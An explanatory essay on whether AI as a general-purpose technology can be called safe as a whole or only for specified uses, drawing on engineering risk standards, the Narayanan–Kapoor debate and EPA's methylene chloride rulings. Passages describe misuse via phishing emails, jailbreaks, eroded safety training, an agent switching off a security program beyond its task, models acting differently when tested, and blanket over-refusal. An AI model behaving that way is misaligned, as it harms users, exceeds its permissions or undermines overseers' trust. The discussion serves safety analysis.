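# Whether a General-Purpose Technology Can Be Called Safe as a Whole or Only in Specific Uses

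## What is being asked, and the words needed to ask it

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it is used in almost every trade and household, as electricity and artificial intelligence (AI) are. People often call such a technology safe or dangerous as a whole, but safety engineers have traditionally judged a particular system in the place where people will use it. A government that clears or bans "AI" is making a much broader decision than a hospital that approves one piece of software for one ward, and the evidence behind the hospital's decision may not help the government.

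One AI model, the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot, can be given three different jobs. In an office, an employee asks it to draft a letter to a supplier, then reads the draft, corrects a date and sends it. At home, a patient asks it whether it is all right to take two medicines together. In an IT department, the model has permission to run commands on the company's computers, and it deletes old files and installs updates without anyone reading each command first.

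Most people would call the model safe for the letter, but they would want to know a good deal more before saying so about the other two jobs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists invented information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current AI systems, and mistakes like these could occur in any of the three jobs. In the letter, an invented delivery date leads to a phone call. A patient who reads an invented reassurance may end up in hospital, and is badly placed to notice the mistake, having asked because they did not know the answer. The flawed command runs before anyone sees it. The report describes AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, as a heightened risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

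The model is the same across different uses, so "is it safe?" has no single obvious answer. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Philadelphia whose participants had no one concise definition of "safety". The word could mean the absence of made-up facts to someone working on chatbots and the absence of collisions to someone working on aircraft. The participants did agree that the harm an unsafe action does depends on its context.

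### Hazard, exposure and risk

Engineers have a settled vocabulary for sorting out such cases. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

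Exposure is contact with the hazard, and ISO/IEC treat it as one part of the probability of harm. The probability also depends on whether something goes wrong during the contact, and on whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. Bleach in a locked cupboard is a hazard, but it poses almost no risk because there is almost no exposure to it. When people loosely call AI "a risk", they are often describing a hazard. They name a possible source of harm without saying who comes into contact with it, how often, or what happens then.

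Some invented figures show how much these omissions matter. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake in one output out of every 1,000, whatever the job, and each job produces 10,000 outputs a month. That gives ten mistakes a month in each job. If letter-writers catch nine mistakes out of ten before sending, one bad letter goes out. If patients catch only two out of ten, eight patients act on wrong advice. If nobody reads the commands, all ten run. The same model with the same error rate is thus eight or ten times as likely to do harm in one job as in another, and that is before anyone considers severity, which separates a botched letter from a poisoned patient much further. (A real assessment would also have to check whether the error rate stays the same from job to job. It probably would not, since Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current systems as "jagged", strong on some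 hard tasks and weak on some easy ones.)

Which precautions are worth having also depends on the conditions of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on the force it can apply to them. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be the maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

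### Why "safe" does not mean free of risk

In everyday speech, "safe" often means protected from every hazard. ISO/IEC call this a misunderstanding and define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". They advise standards writers to avoid the adjective where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers are likely to take "safe" as an assurance that no risk exists.

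The weaker definition exists because every product contains hazards, and some risk remains after designers have done what they can. A kitchen knife sharp enough to cut an onion can also cut a finger. A model that refused every medical question would avoid giving patients wrong advice, but it would also give them no help. If "safe" meant zero risk, no useful product would qualify, and we could not use the word to distinguish good products from bad ones.

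A thing is safe, then, if its risk falls below a level that somebody has to choose. Measurement alone cannot set that level. A trial might find that eight patients in 10,000 act on wrong advice, but people would still have to decide whether eight is too many. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, in light of the current values of society. Those who set it have to weigh the ideal of absolute safety against what is achievable, and consider what the product is for and what further protection would cost. ISO/IEC give no number, but they say the level needs review as technology and knowledge advance, since a precaution that was once too expensive may become affordable.

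The line also depends on the setting. ISO/IEC observe that employers can train their staff and require them to use protective equipment, which may not happen in a home. The IT department in the example could have rules about which commands the model may run, while the patient has no such rules and no training. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, similarly says that the range and level of harm people accept would differ drastically between education and healthcare.

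For AI, regulators and developers often fall back on thresholds for things they can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or its score on a safety test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes such thresholds as proxies for acceptable safety that are often incomplete or dependent on context. A model can meet all of them even if no one has decided how many wrong answers to patients would be too many.

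A safety assessment also has to cover more than accidents during proper use. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer safety terms in Chinese computer science, ties safety to both a system's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC do the same, and count misuse as foreseeable if it results from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children and the elderly. A company that sells a letter-writing assistant can predict that some customers will ask it about their medicines. The company also has to consider harm that occurs without a malfunction, as may happen when a chatbot gives a patient a fluent but wrong answer. McDermid and colleagues describe a growing concern among engineers with whether a system is safe when it operates exactly as intended, a question that older methods tended to skip because they focused on failures.

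*Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases), a 2026 paper that draws lessons for AI from past disasters, rejects the idea of a tolerable level and makes eliminating loss the goal. Under this approach, to call a system safe is to claim that it will avoid losses in every state of the system and its environment that the analysts foresaw. The paper concedes that one can show such a claim to be false but cannot establish it absolutely. This standard is much stricter than ISO/IEC's, but it still needs a context because the claim rests on the analysts' assumptions and their description of the system. They therefore have to say which system they mean and what surroundings they have considered.

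### General-purpose technologies and open-ended use

That is manageable for a helmet but much harder for a technology with thousands of uses. The usual test for a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1992 paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compare electricity with information technology, restate its three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving and so keeps lowering costs for its users, and prompts further inventions.

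Electricity has all three. It went into factories, homes and hospitals. Generators and motors improved for decades. Electricity also made possible the refrigerator and the computer, which the builders of the first dynamos did not have in mind. The light bulb, by contrast, was a great invention but could add little more to productivity growth once most buildings had bulbs.

AI probably belongs in the same category as electricity, though the evidence is still new. *Is generative AI a general purpose technology*, an OECD study, concludes that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, appears to show the three marks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, still call its effect on labour productivity uncertain. Its spread is clearer, as Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems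 every week. They also use the similar phrase "general-purpose AI" in a different sense, to mean models and systems that can perform many different tasks, whatever their role in the economy.

Each of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's marks makes it harder to call a technology safe, starting with its spread. ISO/IEC's procedure for reducing risk first identifies the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards in every stage of use. A committee can finish these steps for a helmet, but nobody can finish them for a technology used in most sectors of the economy. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

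Even a handful of possible uses can be awkward to analyse. Car makers have a method for analysing a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* describes one such case, a flat electric motor, on which one of its authors advised. One car might have a motor for each wheel, another might have one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and a third might have motors only at the back. McDermid and colleagues report that dealing with this variety is more complex than dealing with an actual design. A language model can go into far more arrangements than a car motor.

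Steady improvement means that a technology can change after it has been judged. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, rather than defining its abilities beforehand. An outside supplier may also update the model inside a product whose owner has no control over the change. A verdict reached in spring may therefore describe a version that nobody is running by autumn. Further inventions also bring uses that did not exist at the time of the judgement. For example, an inspector who declared electricity safe in 1900 could not have considered the microwave oven.

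### Four things a claim can be about

People who argue over whether AI is safe are often talking about different things. A safety claim can be about a model, a system, a use or a domain.

| What the claim is about | What it takes in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI component, before anyone adds tools, instructions, filters or users | "This language model is safe." |
| System | The model together with its tools, safeguards, operators and surroundings | "The hospital's chatbot, with its filter and the pharmacist who checks its answers, is safe." |
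| Use | A given system, for a stated purpose, with stated users and conditions | "The hospital's chatbot is safe for reminding adult patients when to take their tablets, as long as a pharmacist checks the schedule." |
| Domain | A whole technology together with all its uses | "AI is safe." |

McDermid and colleagues trace part of the confusion to two professional traditions that use the word "safety" for different questions. People who work on the most advanced AI models tend to ask what a model could do, whoever uses it, such as whether it could explain how to make a bomb. Traditional safety engineers ask whether a given system will do its job safely in a given place, such as whether it can plan a voyage for an unmanned ship. Researchers also disagree about whether the word applies to a model at all. Narayanan and Kapoor largely deny that it does in *AI safety is not a model property*, while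 *AI safety is sometimes a model property* defends a limited version of the claim.

The boundary between a model and a system is partly a matter of choice. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. One analyst may count the filter as part of the system, while another counts only the language model and treats the filter as an external control. They could agree on every fact about the filter and still disagree about whether "the system" is safe.

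A use-level claim is the longest because its author has to specify the purpose, the users and the conditions. The letter, the patient's question and the commands need three such claims, and good evidence for one may have little bearing on the others. A domain-level claim is the shortest. Taken literally, it covers all three jobs and every other job, including those nobody has thought of yet.

One view is that a general-purpose technology can be judged safe or dangerous as a whole, because it has hazards of its own that are present in every use. People make this kind of judgement when they call electricity safe or AI dangerous.

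*Unsafe at any AUC* gives a recent version of the opposing answer, that only a system in a context of use can be safe. On this view, calling a system "safe" has no definite meaning until someone specifies who will use it, for what, and under which conditions.

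## Settling what the claim is about: a model, a system, a use or a whole technology

*AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument for judging only uses. They objected to the assumption that examining a model would show whether it was safe. Companies made this assumption when they invested heavily in red teaming, which means attacking their own models before release to find weaknesses. Researchers made it when they tried to get models to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and policymakers made it when they looked for the amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

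### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor's chief example is a phishing email, a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. An attacker asks a language model to write to an employee about an urgent deadline and include a link to click. In small tests of their own, they found that models could use public information to write persuasive messages of this kind, tailored to one person. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the attacker never shows that page to the model. An honest colleague might ask for almost the same email about a real deadline, so to be sure that a model never writes a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

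Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output does harm depends on what somebody does with it. The model receives only the request, and an attacker can leave out anything that would reveal its purpose. Training therefore cannot make the model reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and its developer must either refuse a great deal of legitimate work or help some attackers. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, we cannot ask a meaningful safety question until we have specified a context.

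Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its own rules. That would not solve this problem, because a model that writes the phishing email has broken no rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples follow the same pattern. A model that refused to write anything false would still be useful to a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing himself. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so ensuring that a model never helped one would mean making it refuse all bioengineering questions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the information was on the internet anyway, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result.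 This last point is weaker than the rest because it depends on how much a model can help with the hard parts, and a better model could help more.

The essay is also narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and it says the argument applies less strongly to other failures. For example, it says that studying the model makes sense when people rely on a flawed one for medical advice. A patient who asks about two medicines has no hidden purpose, and the model's error rate is much of what a hospital would want to know.

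### System safety

The idea that safety belongs to a whole system is older than language models. System safety, a branch of engineering that owes much to Nancy Leveson, treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it can't be determined by examining each part separately. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) uses a car as an example. The car's safety depends on how the brake and the self-driving software interact, on constraints such as a required braking distance, and on feedback such as dashboard alerts. If the software's designers assumed a shorter stopping distance than the brake can deliver, the car can crash even though the brake and the software both work to specification.

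Roel Dobbe applied this approach to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026) restates it with evidence from past disasters. One of its cases is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways, pilots did not learn of the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

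The same paper describes a healthcare AI model whose developers wanted to direct care to the sickest patients and used healthcare costs as a measure of how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Such a model might be sound for forecasting costs, and an insurer could use it to plan a budget, but it did harm when used to measure who needed care.

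*Unsafe at any AUC* applies the lesson to the scores that developers publish for fairness, robustness or alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). These scores measure properties of a component, and according to the paper, good scores are necessary for safety but do not establish it. That seems right, but it does not fully support the slogan "safety is not a model property", because one bad component can make every system that contains it unsafe. For example, a brake that fails at random makes any car fitted with it dangerous, and engineers can find the fault by testing the brake alone on a bench.

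### Three disputes in one

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He accepts many of their points but argues that safety measures sometimes make sense at the level of the model, and at other times at the level of the system or the place of deployment. He says choosing well takes skill, and he finds blanket statements that exclude either level unhelpful.

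The two positions are largely compatible, although their titles contradict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue that the question "is this model safe?" is incomplete. O'Keefe argues that work on the model is sometimes worth doing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this too, and say outright that red teaming and alignment are not useless. The dispute conflates three independent claims: that "safe" is meaningful when applied to a model, that measures applied to the model reduce harm, and that the model's developer should be held responsible for the harm.

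Whether safety measures applied to the model itself work is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor grant that alignment has reduced harmful and biased outputs and made casual misuse somewhat harder, but they call refusals "extremely brittle" against people who mean to misuse a model. The Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* is largely sympathetic to them, but it cites recent work suggesting that changes to the training data may be highly effective against certain harms, even in models that anyone can download. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what AI systems can do, sorts measures into those that act on the training data, those that change the model's internal workings, and those that filter inputs, outputs and actions during use. It recommends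 combining them because each kind fails in a different way.

None of this evidence requires an agreed definition of "safe" for a model. A speed limiter on a lorry prevents deaths, even though nobody can say whether the lorry is safe without knowing the road, the load and the driver.

Deciding whether safety belongs to a model or to its use does not settle who is responsible for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people go on believing in safe models because the belief is convenient. A company could certify its model, release it, and be liable only if the guarantee failed. The opposite belief can be convenient too, because if safety lies wholly in the use, a developer can blame the user for whatever goes wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a medical chatbot that recommends medicines the patient should not take, where the blame falls on the nurse whose job has become checking its answers.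 Narayanan and Kapoor think safety depends on context, but they also think developers should, morally, bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones. They admit that the law has no tool to enforce this.

### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues call the traditional engineering approach, which judges a system where it is used, "downstream" safety. They use "upstream" safety for the work that developers of general-purpose models do before anyone has chosen an application.

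Downstream and upstream safety work start from opposite ends. A downstream engineer starts with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and traces it back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve or a failed resistor. Because she knows what the pump is for, she can then design it so that no single failure produces the hazard. Upstream work starts with what a model can do. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, sets "critical capability levels" in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research. The company then tests whether a model has reached one. In downstream terms, such an ability is not yet a hazard. A model that could acquire the resources to run more copies of itself might use them to cause damage, to make pictures of cats or to search for early signs of cancer.

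Figures from one tradition are easy to misread in the other. Downstream engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations, or fewer, while upstream tests have reported jailbreaks that succeed in tens of percent of attempts, which looks hopeless by comparison. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out. For example, a jailbreak could kill someone if it makes a chatbot alter a dose, but is only a nuisance if it makes the chatbot swear.

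Upstream findings can still be useful downstream if someone translates them. For instance, models may go wrong when the world differs from their training data. An engineer responsible for a self-driving car can turn this into questions she can answer. If the car was trained on French roads, are any German signs missing from its training data? Do signs that look alike mean the same thing, and are they the same size, so that the camera picks them up at the same distance? McDermid and colleagues regard finding a general method for this translation as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, buyers can use a good upstream result as a starting point, but they still have to investigate their own use.

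### A standard that could be failed

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim argues that checking a model's safety is meaningless without a standard. He contrasts language models with a metal rod, which is rated for a certain load, for a certain time, within a certain range of temperatures. Engineers can test all of this, and the same rod may pass in one temperature range and fail in another. Language models have no such specification of what they must and must not do, or where people must not use them. A red team can test for known failures, but nobody has agreed what result would make a model fail. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has said what it is safe for, verified that, and told people not to use it for anything else.

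A commenter on the post fairly objected that a rod in a car holds or breaks whether or not a standard exists. Without a standard, nobody is entitled to call the rod safe, but the rod is no weaker. The commenter added that passing a standard helps only if the standard is reasonable. Manheim agreed that he had worded his point badly and explained that it was about people's claims and their confidence in them. That point still holds, and anyone who says "this model is safe" should be able to say what finding would make them withdraw the statement.

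Another commenter took the use-only view, arguing that, apart from some exotic worries, only applications of models can be unsafe. But he also praised a red-teaming exercise on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for showing that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that was not already dangerous. This is a claim about a model across nearly all its uses. It also meets Manheim's demand, because the claim specifies the failures and the test could have found them.

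### Writing the claim out

We can put these points into one statement:

> "X is safe" means that risk(X, u, c) ≤ t for every use u and condition c in a stated set S.

X is the thing being judged, such as a model or a system. A use u is a purpose, such as advising patients about their pills. A condition c covers who the users are, what safeguards they have and where they work. S lists the combinations of use and condition that the speaker means to vouch for, and t is the highest tolerable risk, which may differ from one use to another.

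The invented figures from the office, the home and the IT department show that changing S can make the statement true or false even when the model stays the same. Of the ten serious mistakes a month in each job, one got through in the letters, eight in the answers to patients and all ten in the commands. Suppose the office can accept five bad letters a month, the health service one misadvised patient, and the IT department two faulty commands. If S contains only the letters, the model is safe, because one is less than five. If we add the patients, the claim becomes false, because eight is more than one. If a pharmacist checks the answers and catches nine mistakes in ten before any patient sees them, at most one patient a month is misled, and the claim is true again. Adding the unread commands makes the claim false again, because ten is more than two.

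A claim that holds for a set also holds for every subset of it, but may fail for a larger set. Adding combinations to S therefore makes the claim stronger and harder to support. The unqualified claim "This model is safe" covers every use under every condition, so a single combination above the threshold refutes it.

That combination does have to be above the threshold. One phishing email from a language model does not refute anything until we estimate how likely such attacks are and how much damage they do. The result also depends on which risk we measure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with older models and other tools. Working with a larger group, they found that openly released models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people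 without their consent. So a model might pass on marginal risk and fail on total risk in the same use.

"AI is unsafe" is ambiguous in a way that "AI is safe" is not. It may mean that at least one use is above the risk threshold, which is easy to show and true of almost any powerful technology, or that every use is, which is a very strong claim. When someone cites a phishing attack as evidence that AI is unsafe, the example supports the first claim, but listeners may think the speaker means the second.

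The statement also clears up part of the dispute over models and systems. When we judge a model by itself, its filters, tools and operators are all conditions, so S has to cover every combination of them or specify which ones are assumed. When we judge a system, many of these are fixed parts of X, so fewer combinations remain to check. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives an extreme example, a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable the model inside, a safety claim about this system is easy to support because the system can do so little, and the claim is very weak evidence about the same model in a hospital.

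So "safe" can be meaningful for a model if the speaker specifies S, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the claim is incomplete without it. A speaker can also cheat by leaving S empty, which makes the statement true of anything, even a bomb, because no combination remains that could make it false. A vendor empties S after the fact by calling a product safe and then describing each use that goes wrong as one the product was never meant for. Manheim's title warns against this kind of claim.

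### Rating a whole technology

Some people want a verdict on a whole technology anyway. Crawford (2023) proposed a four-level scale for this in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* The last column of the table restates each level as a set of conditions.

| Level | Description | Crawford's examples | Conditions under which the risk is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can use it safely | The most harmful drugs, the most destructive weapons | None |
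| 2 | Safe only with great care | Flying a commercial airliner, running a power plant | Trained professionals |
| 3 | Safe unless someone is reckless or malicious | Driving a car, taking prescription drugs | Ordinary users acting in good faith and with normal care |
| 4 | Nobody can do serious harm with it | Many household goods | Any user, whatever their intentions |

The scale is useful for explaining why people talk past each other. If AI is at level 2 or 3, someone thinking of trained users can truthfully call it safe because those users can avoid the known pitfalls, and someone thinking of malicious users can truthfully call it dangerous because those users could do a lot of harm with it.

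Crawford's scale is less good at rating a general-purpose technology, as his own examples show. He puts taking prescription drugs at level 3 but prescribing them at level 2. Running a power plant is at level 2, while switching on a lamp at home would presumably be at level 4. The levels apply to activities, so neither "drugs" nor "electricity" has a level. The scale accounts for the user's care and intentions but leaves out the purpose, which is what varies most in a technology with thousands of uses. Crawford calls the scale oversimplified and says safety is a property of a technology as embedded in a social system, with its laws and culture.

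Level 1 is the exception, because Crawford places the strongest argument for AI doom there, that even the most carefully designed system would take over the world and kill everyone. If that argument were correct, the differences between letters, tablets and commands would no longer matter, and it would be appropriate to judge the whole domain, at least for AI of that power. Its supporters would have to show that no condition makes the risk tolerable, which is much more than showing that one use is bad.

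### When the user does not choose the use

The view that only uses can be safe assumes that somebody other than the model fixes the use. This is true of the letter, which the employee asks for and decides whether to send. It is doubtful for agents, which choose their own actions on the way to a goal. The IT department sets the tasks, but the model decides which files are old and which commands to run. It might switch off a security program that is slowing down an update. Nobody would have included that in S, but the model's permissions would allow it. Agents have left their assigned tasks during tests. For an agent, then, S has to contain everything its permissions allow, even if it has been assigned only a few tasks.

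Human users do not keep to the stated use either. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* mentions long conversations with chatbots, which developers did not anticipate and which can weaken a model's safety training. Carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars, even where a contract prohibits it. This is a smaller difficulty than the one agents pose, because an operator can study how customers behave and add foreseeable misuse to S, while an agent's choices may be harder to list in advance.

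In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will keep control of AI systems and extend their trust gradually. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but treat it as an engineering problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this view, including the idea that control would be enough without alignment.

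Trusting a model in stages poses a difficulty for the use-only view, whoever is right about control. The stages work only if good behaviour in an unimportant job is evidence about behaviour in an important one. The two jobs are different uses of the same model, so the evidence depends on some tendency that the model carries from one to the other, such as respecting limits that nobody spelled out. That is close to what the other side means by a safe model. If no such tendency exists, success with the paperclips is no evidence about how the model will handle the payroll, and the stages offer little protection. They may even mislead the owner if the model can behave well only while it is being tested.

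A model could also cause harm before it has any users, while its developer is still training or testing it, and judging it use by use would then start too late. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects that many proposals for regulating AI do not address what it takes to create powerful AI safely.

### When harm does not show in the output

The view that models themselves can be safe depends on the doubtful assumption that harm can be recognised without context. This is sometimes possible. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. Knowing more about the user would not change the verdict in these cases, so it makes sense to have the model refuse.

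They first put sexual images of adults made without consent on the same list, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot tell whether the person pictured has agreed. They still think that refusing to make any nude images is worthwhile, but that refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. This correction is perhaps the most useful passage in the essay because it adds a second test. Even where a model cannot recognise the harmful cases, a developer can remove the whole class of outputs if the legitimate ones are few or unimportant enough to give up, which is far from true of emails.

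Harm can also arise from a combination of steps. *AI as Normal Technology* describes an attacker who scans social media profiles, finds people who have posted personal details, writes to each of them, and then exploits the accounts whose passwords he has captured. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is hard to accept for the last one, but the earlier steps support their point. Only the attacker's own program contains the plan that connects the steps, and a model that handles one step has no information about the others. For anyone who wants to put firm limits on a model, *Position* includes among the open problems knowledge with both good and bad uses and the combining of harmless abilities into new ones.

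Narayanan and Kapoor advise against giving the model more context, such as access to the user's personal information, to help it judge intent. Doing so goes against the rule in computer security that a program should have only the access it needs, and it creates a new store of private data for attackers to steal. They prefer to let the company that hosts the model watch for misuse. A human analyst reviewing all of an account's requests, perhaps hundreds, has much more evidence than a model that must answer them one at a time. However, this safeguard is part of the system, and it disappears when an attacker downloads a model and runs it on his own computer.

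One way to argue that a model itself is safe is to show that it lacks a dangerous ability. It then lacks that ability for every user, whatever they intend or conceal, so the argument doesn't depend on the model detecting harm. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It doesn't work for phishing, because the ability to write a convincing email is the same one that honest customers are paying for. It is more promising where the dangerous ability is rare and separable from the useful ones.

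Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved slightly towards judging models before anyone knows their uses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They would not rely on such measures for long, because they estimate that downloadable models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Keeping a dangerous model off the market would then delay its misuse only until anyone could download a similar one.

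## Choosing whether to judge the whole or each use: chemicals, medicines, foods and electricity

Regulators of chemicals, medicines, foods and electricity have all had to decide whether to judge a thing as a whole or one use at a time. United States chemicals law has the most explicit record of this choice, because officials judged the same solvent both ways and then had to defend the change in court.

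The Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide whether "a chemical substance" poses an "unreasonable risk" to human health or the environment "under the conditions of use". If it does, EPA must restrict the substance, but only as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk. A condition of use is any intended, known or reasonably foreseeable circumstance in which people make, process, distribute, use or dispose of the substance. Importing a solvent is one condition of use, and stripping paint with it in a garage is another.

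EPA can therefore draw up a finite list of uses for each chemical. When it revised its procedures, EPA (2024) explained that the list includes old products still in place and traces of the chemical left as impurities in other goods. The list leaves out intentional misuse and freak accidents. A comparable list for a language model could hardly leave out intentional misuse.

Both sides based their arguments on the wording of the Act. EPA argued in 2024 that officials must judge the substance, and that the plural "conditions" meant they should first consider all its uses together. Its critics replied that the phrase "under the conditions of use" applies to the whole question, so nobody can determine a chemical's risk separately from how people use it.

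### One solvent, judged twice

Methylene chloride is a volatile solvent that factories, tradespeople and households have long used for tasks such as removing paint. It can cause cancer, coma, oxygen starvation and death. In 2019 EPA wrote a rule limited to consumer paint removal, then turned to all the other uses.

| Date | Step | Unit of judgement | Result for methylene chloride |
|---|---|---|---|
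| July 2017 | EPA issues its first procedures under the amended Act | Each use, in practice | None yet |
| June 2020 | EPA completes its evaluation | Each use | Unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses; EPA clears the other six |
| November 2022 | EPA revises the verdict | The substance | Unreasonable risk, which 52 of 53 uses drive; EPA withdraws the six clearances |
| 2024 | EPA issues new procedures and a methylene chloride rule | The substance | Ban on 40 uses, conditions on 13 |
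| September 2025 | EPA proposes to reverse its procedures | Each use | None |
| 15 September 2026 | The Fifth Circuit decides *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* | Each use | The court cancels the 2022 verdict and the 2024 rule |
| 4 November 2026 | EPA sends its final procedures to the White House for review | Each use | None |

The 2017 procedures told officials to decide whether "the chemical substance" presented an unreasonable risk "under each condition of uses [sic]", wording that gave some support both to judging the substance as a whole and to judging each use. In 2019 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, declined to rule on a challenge to use-by-use judgements because it could not tell whether EPA would make any. EPA then made them in its first ten evaluations. For methylene chloride, it found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 uses and no such risk in six, according to *Appellate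 Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026).

After a change of administration, EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Revision to Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Risk Determination* (2022) replaced the 53 determinations for individual uses with a single one. EPA found that methylene chloride "as a whole chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk, and it based this finding on 52 of the 53 uses.

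The count rose from 47 to 52 because of a separate change that EPA made at the same time as it switched to judging the chemical as a whole. In 2020 it had assumed, for several uses, that workers always wore suitable respirators or gloves. In 2022 it dropped that assumption, partly because some workers fall outside federal workplace safety rules and some employers break them. The protective equipment had the same role as the pharmacist in the earlier medicines example, and without assuming it, EPA counted five more uses. EPA did no new scientific analysis for the revision, so it would presumably have counted the same 52 uses if it had kept judging each one separately.

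The switch from judging each use to judging the whole chemical did, by itself, remove one use's clearance. In 2020 EPA had issued a formal order clearing the six uses, and in 2022 it withdrew the order for all of them. It had added five of them to its list of uses that drive the risk, but not the sixth.

The 2024 rule followed from the revised verdict. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the rule prohibited 40 uses and allowed 13 industrial and commercial uses under conditions such as air monitoring. It limited workers' average exposure over eight hours to two parts per million, compared with 25 under the existing workplace standard.

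### What the court decided

A three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit unanimously threw out the rule and the determination behind it. By then, EPA was reconsidering two legal positions from its brief and had told the court that it would not defend them at oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

The judges held that the Act clearly requires EPA to assess the risk of each condition of use. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* explains that the judges also thought EPA needed a better reason for abandoning its earlier approach than a new reading of the same text. They found further support in the parts of the Act that block state laws use by use. EPA could not rely on "risks associated with some uses to regulate all uses", as National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride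 Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* puts it.

*East Fork* decided what one statute means, and it does not prove that only specific uses can be called safe. The judges did not have to decide whether separate judgements protect people better. They also found faults that would have put the rule at risk even if EPA had judged each use separately. They held that EPA had to take protective equipment into account where the evidence showed that workers wore it, and they criticised it for basing each of its two exposure limits on a single study. They held that "unreasonable risk" does not mean any risk at all, which is close to ISO/IEC's definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk. They also found that EPA had not shown its bans to be necessary or properly considered the alternatives.

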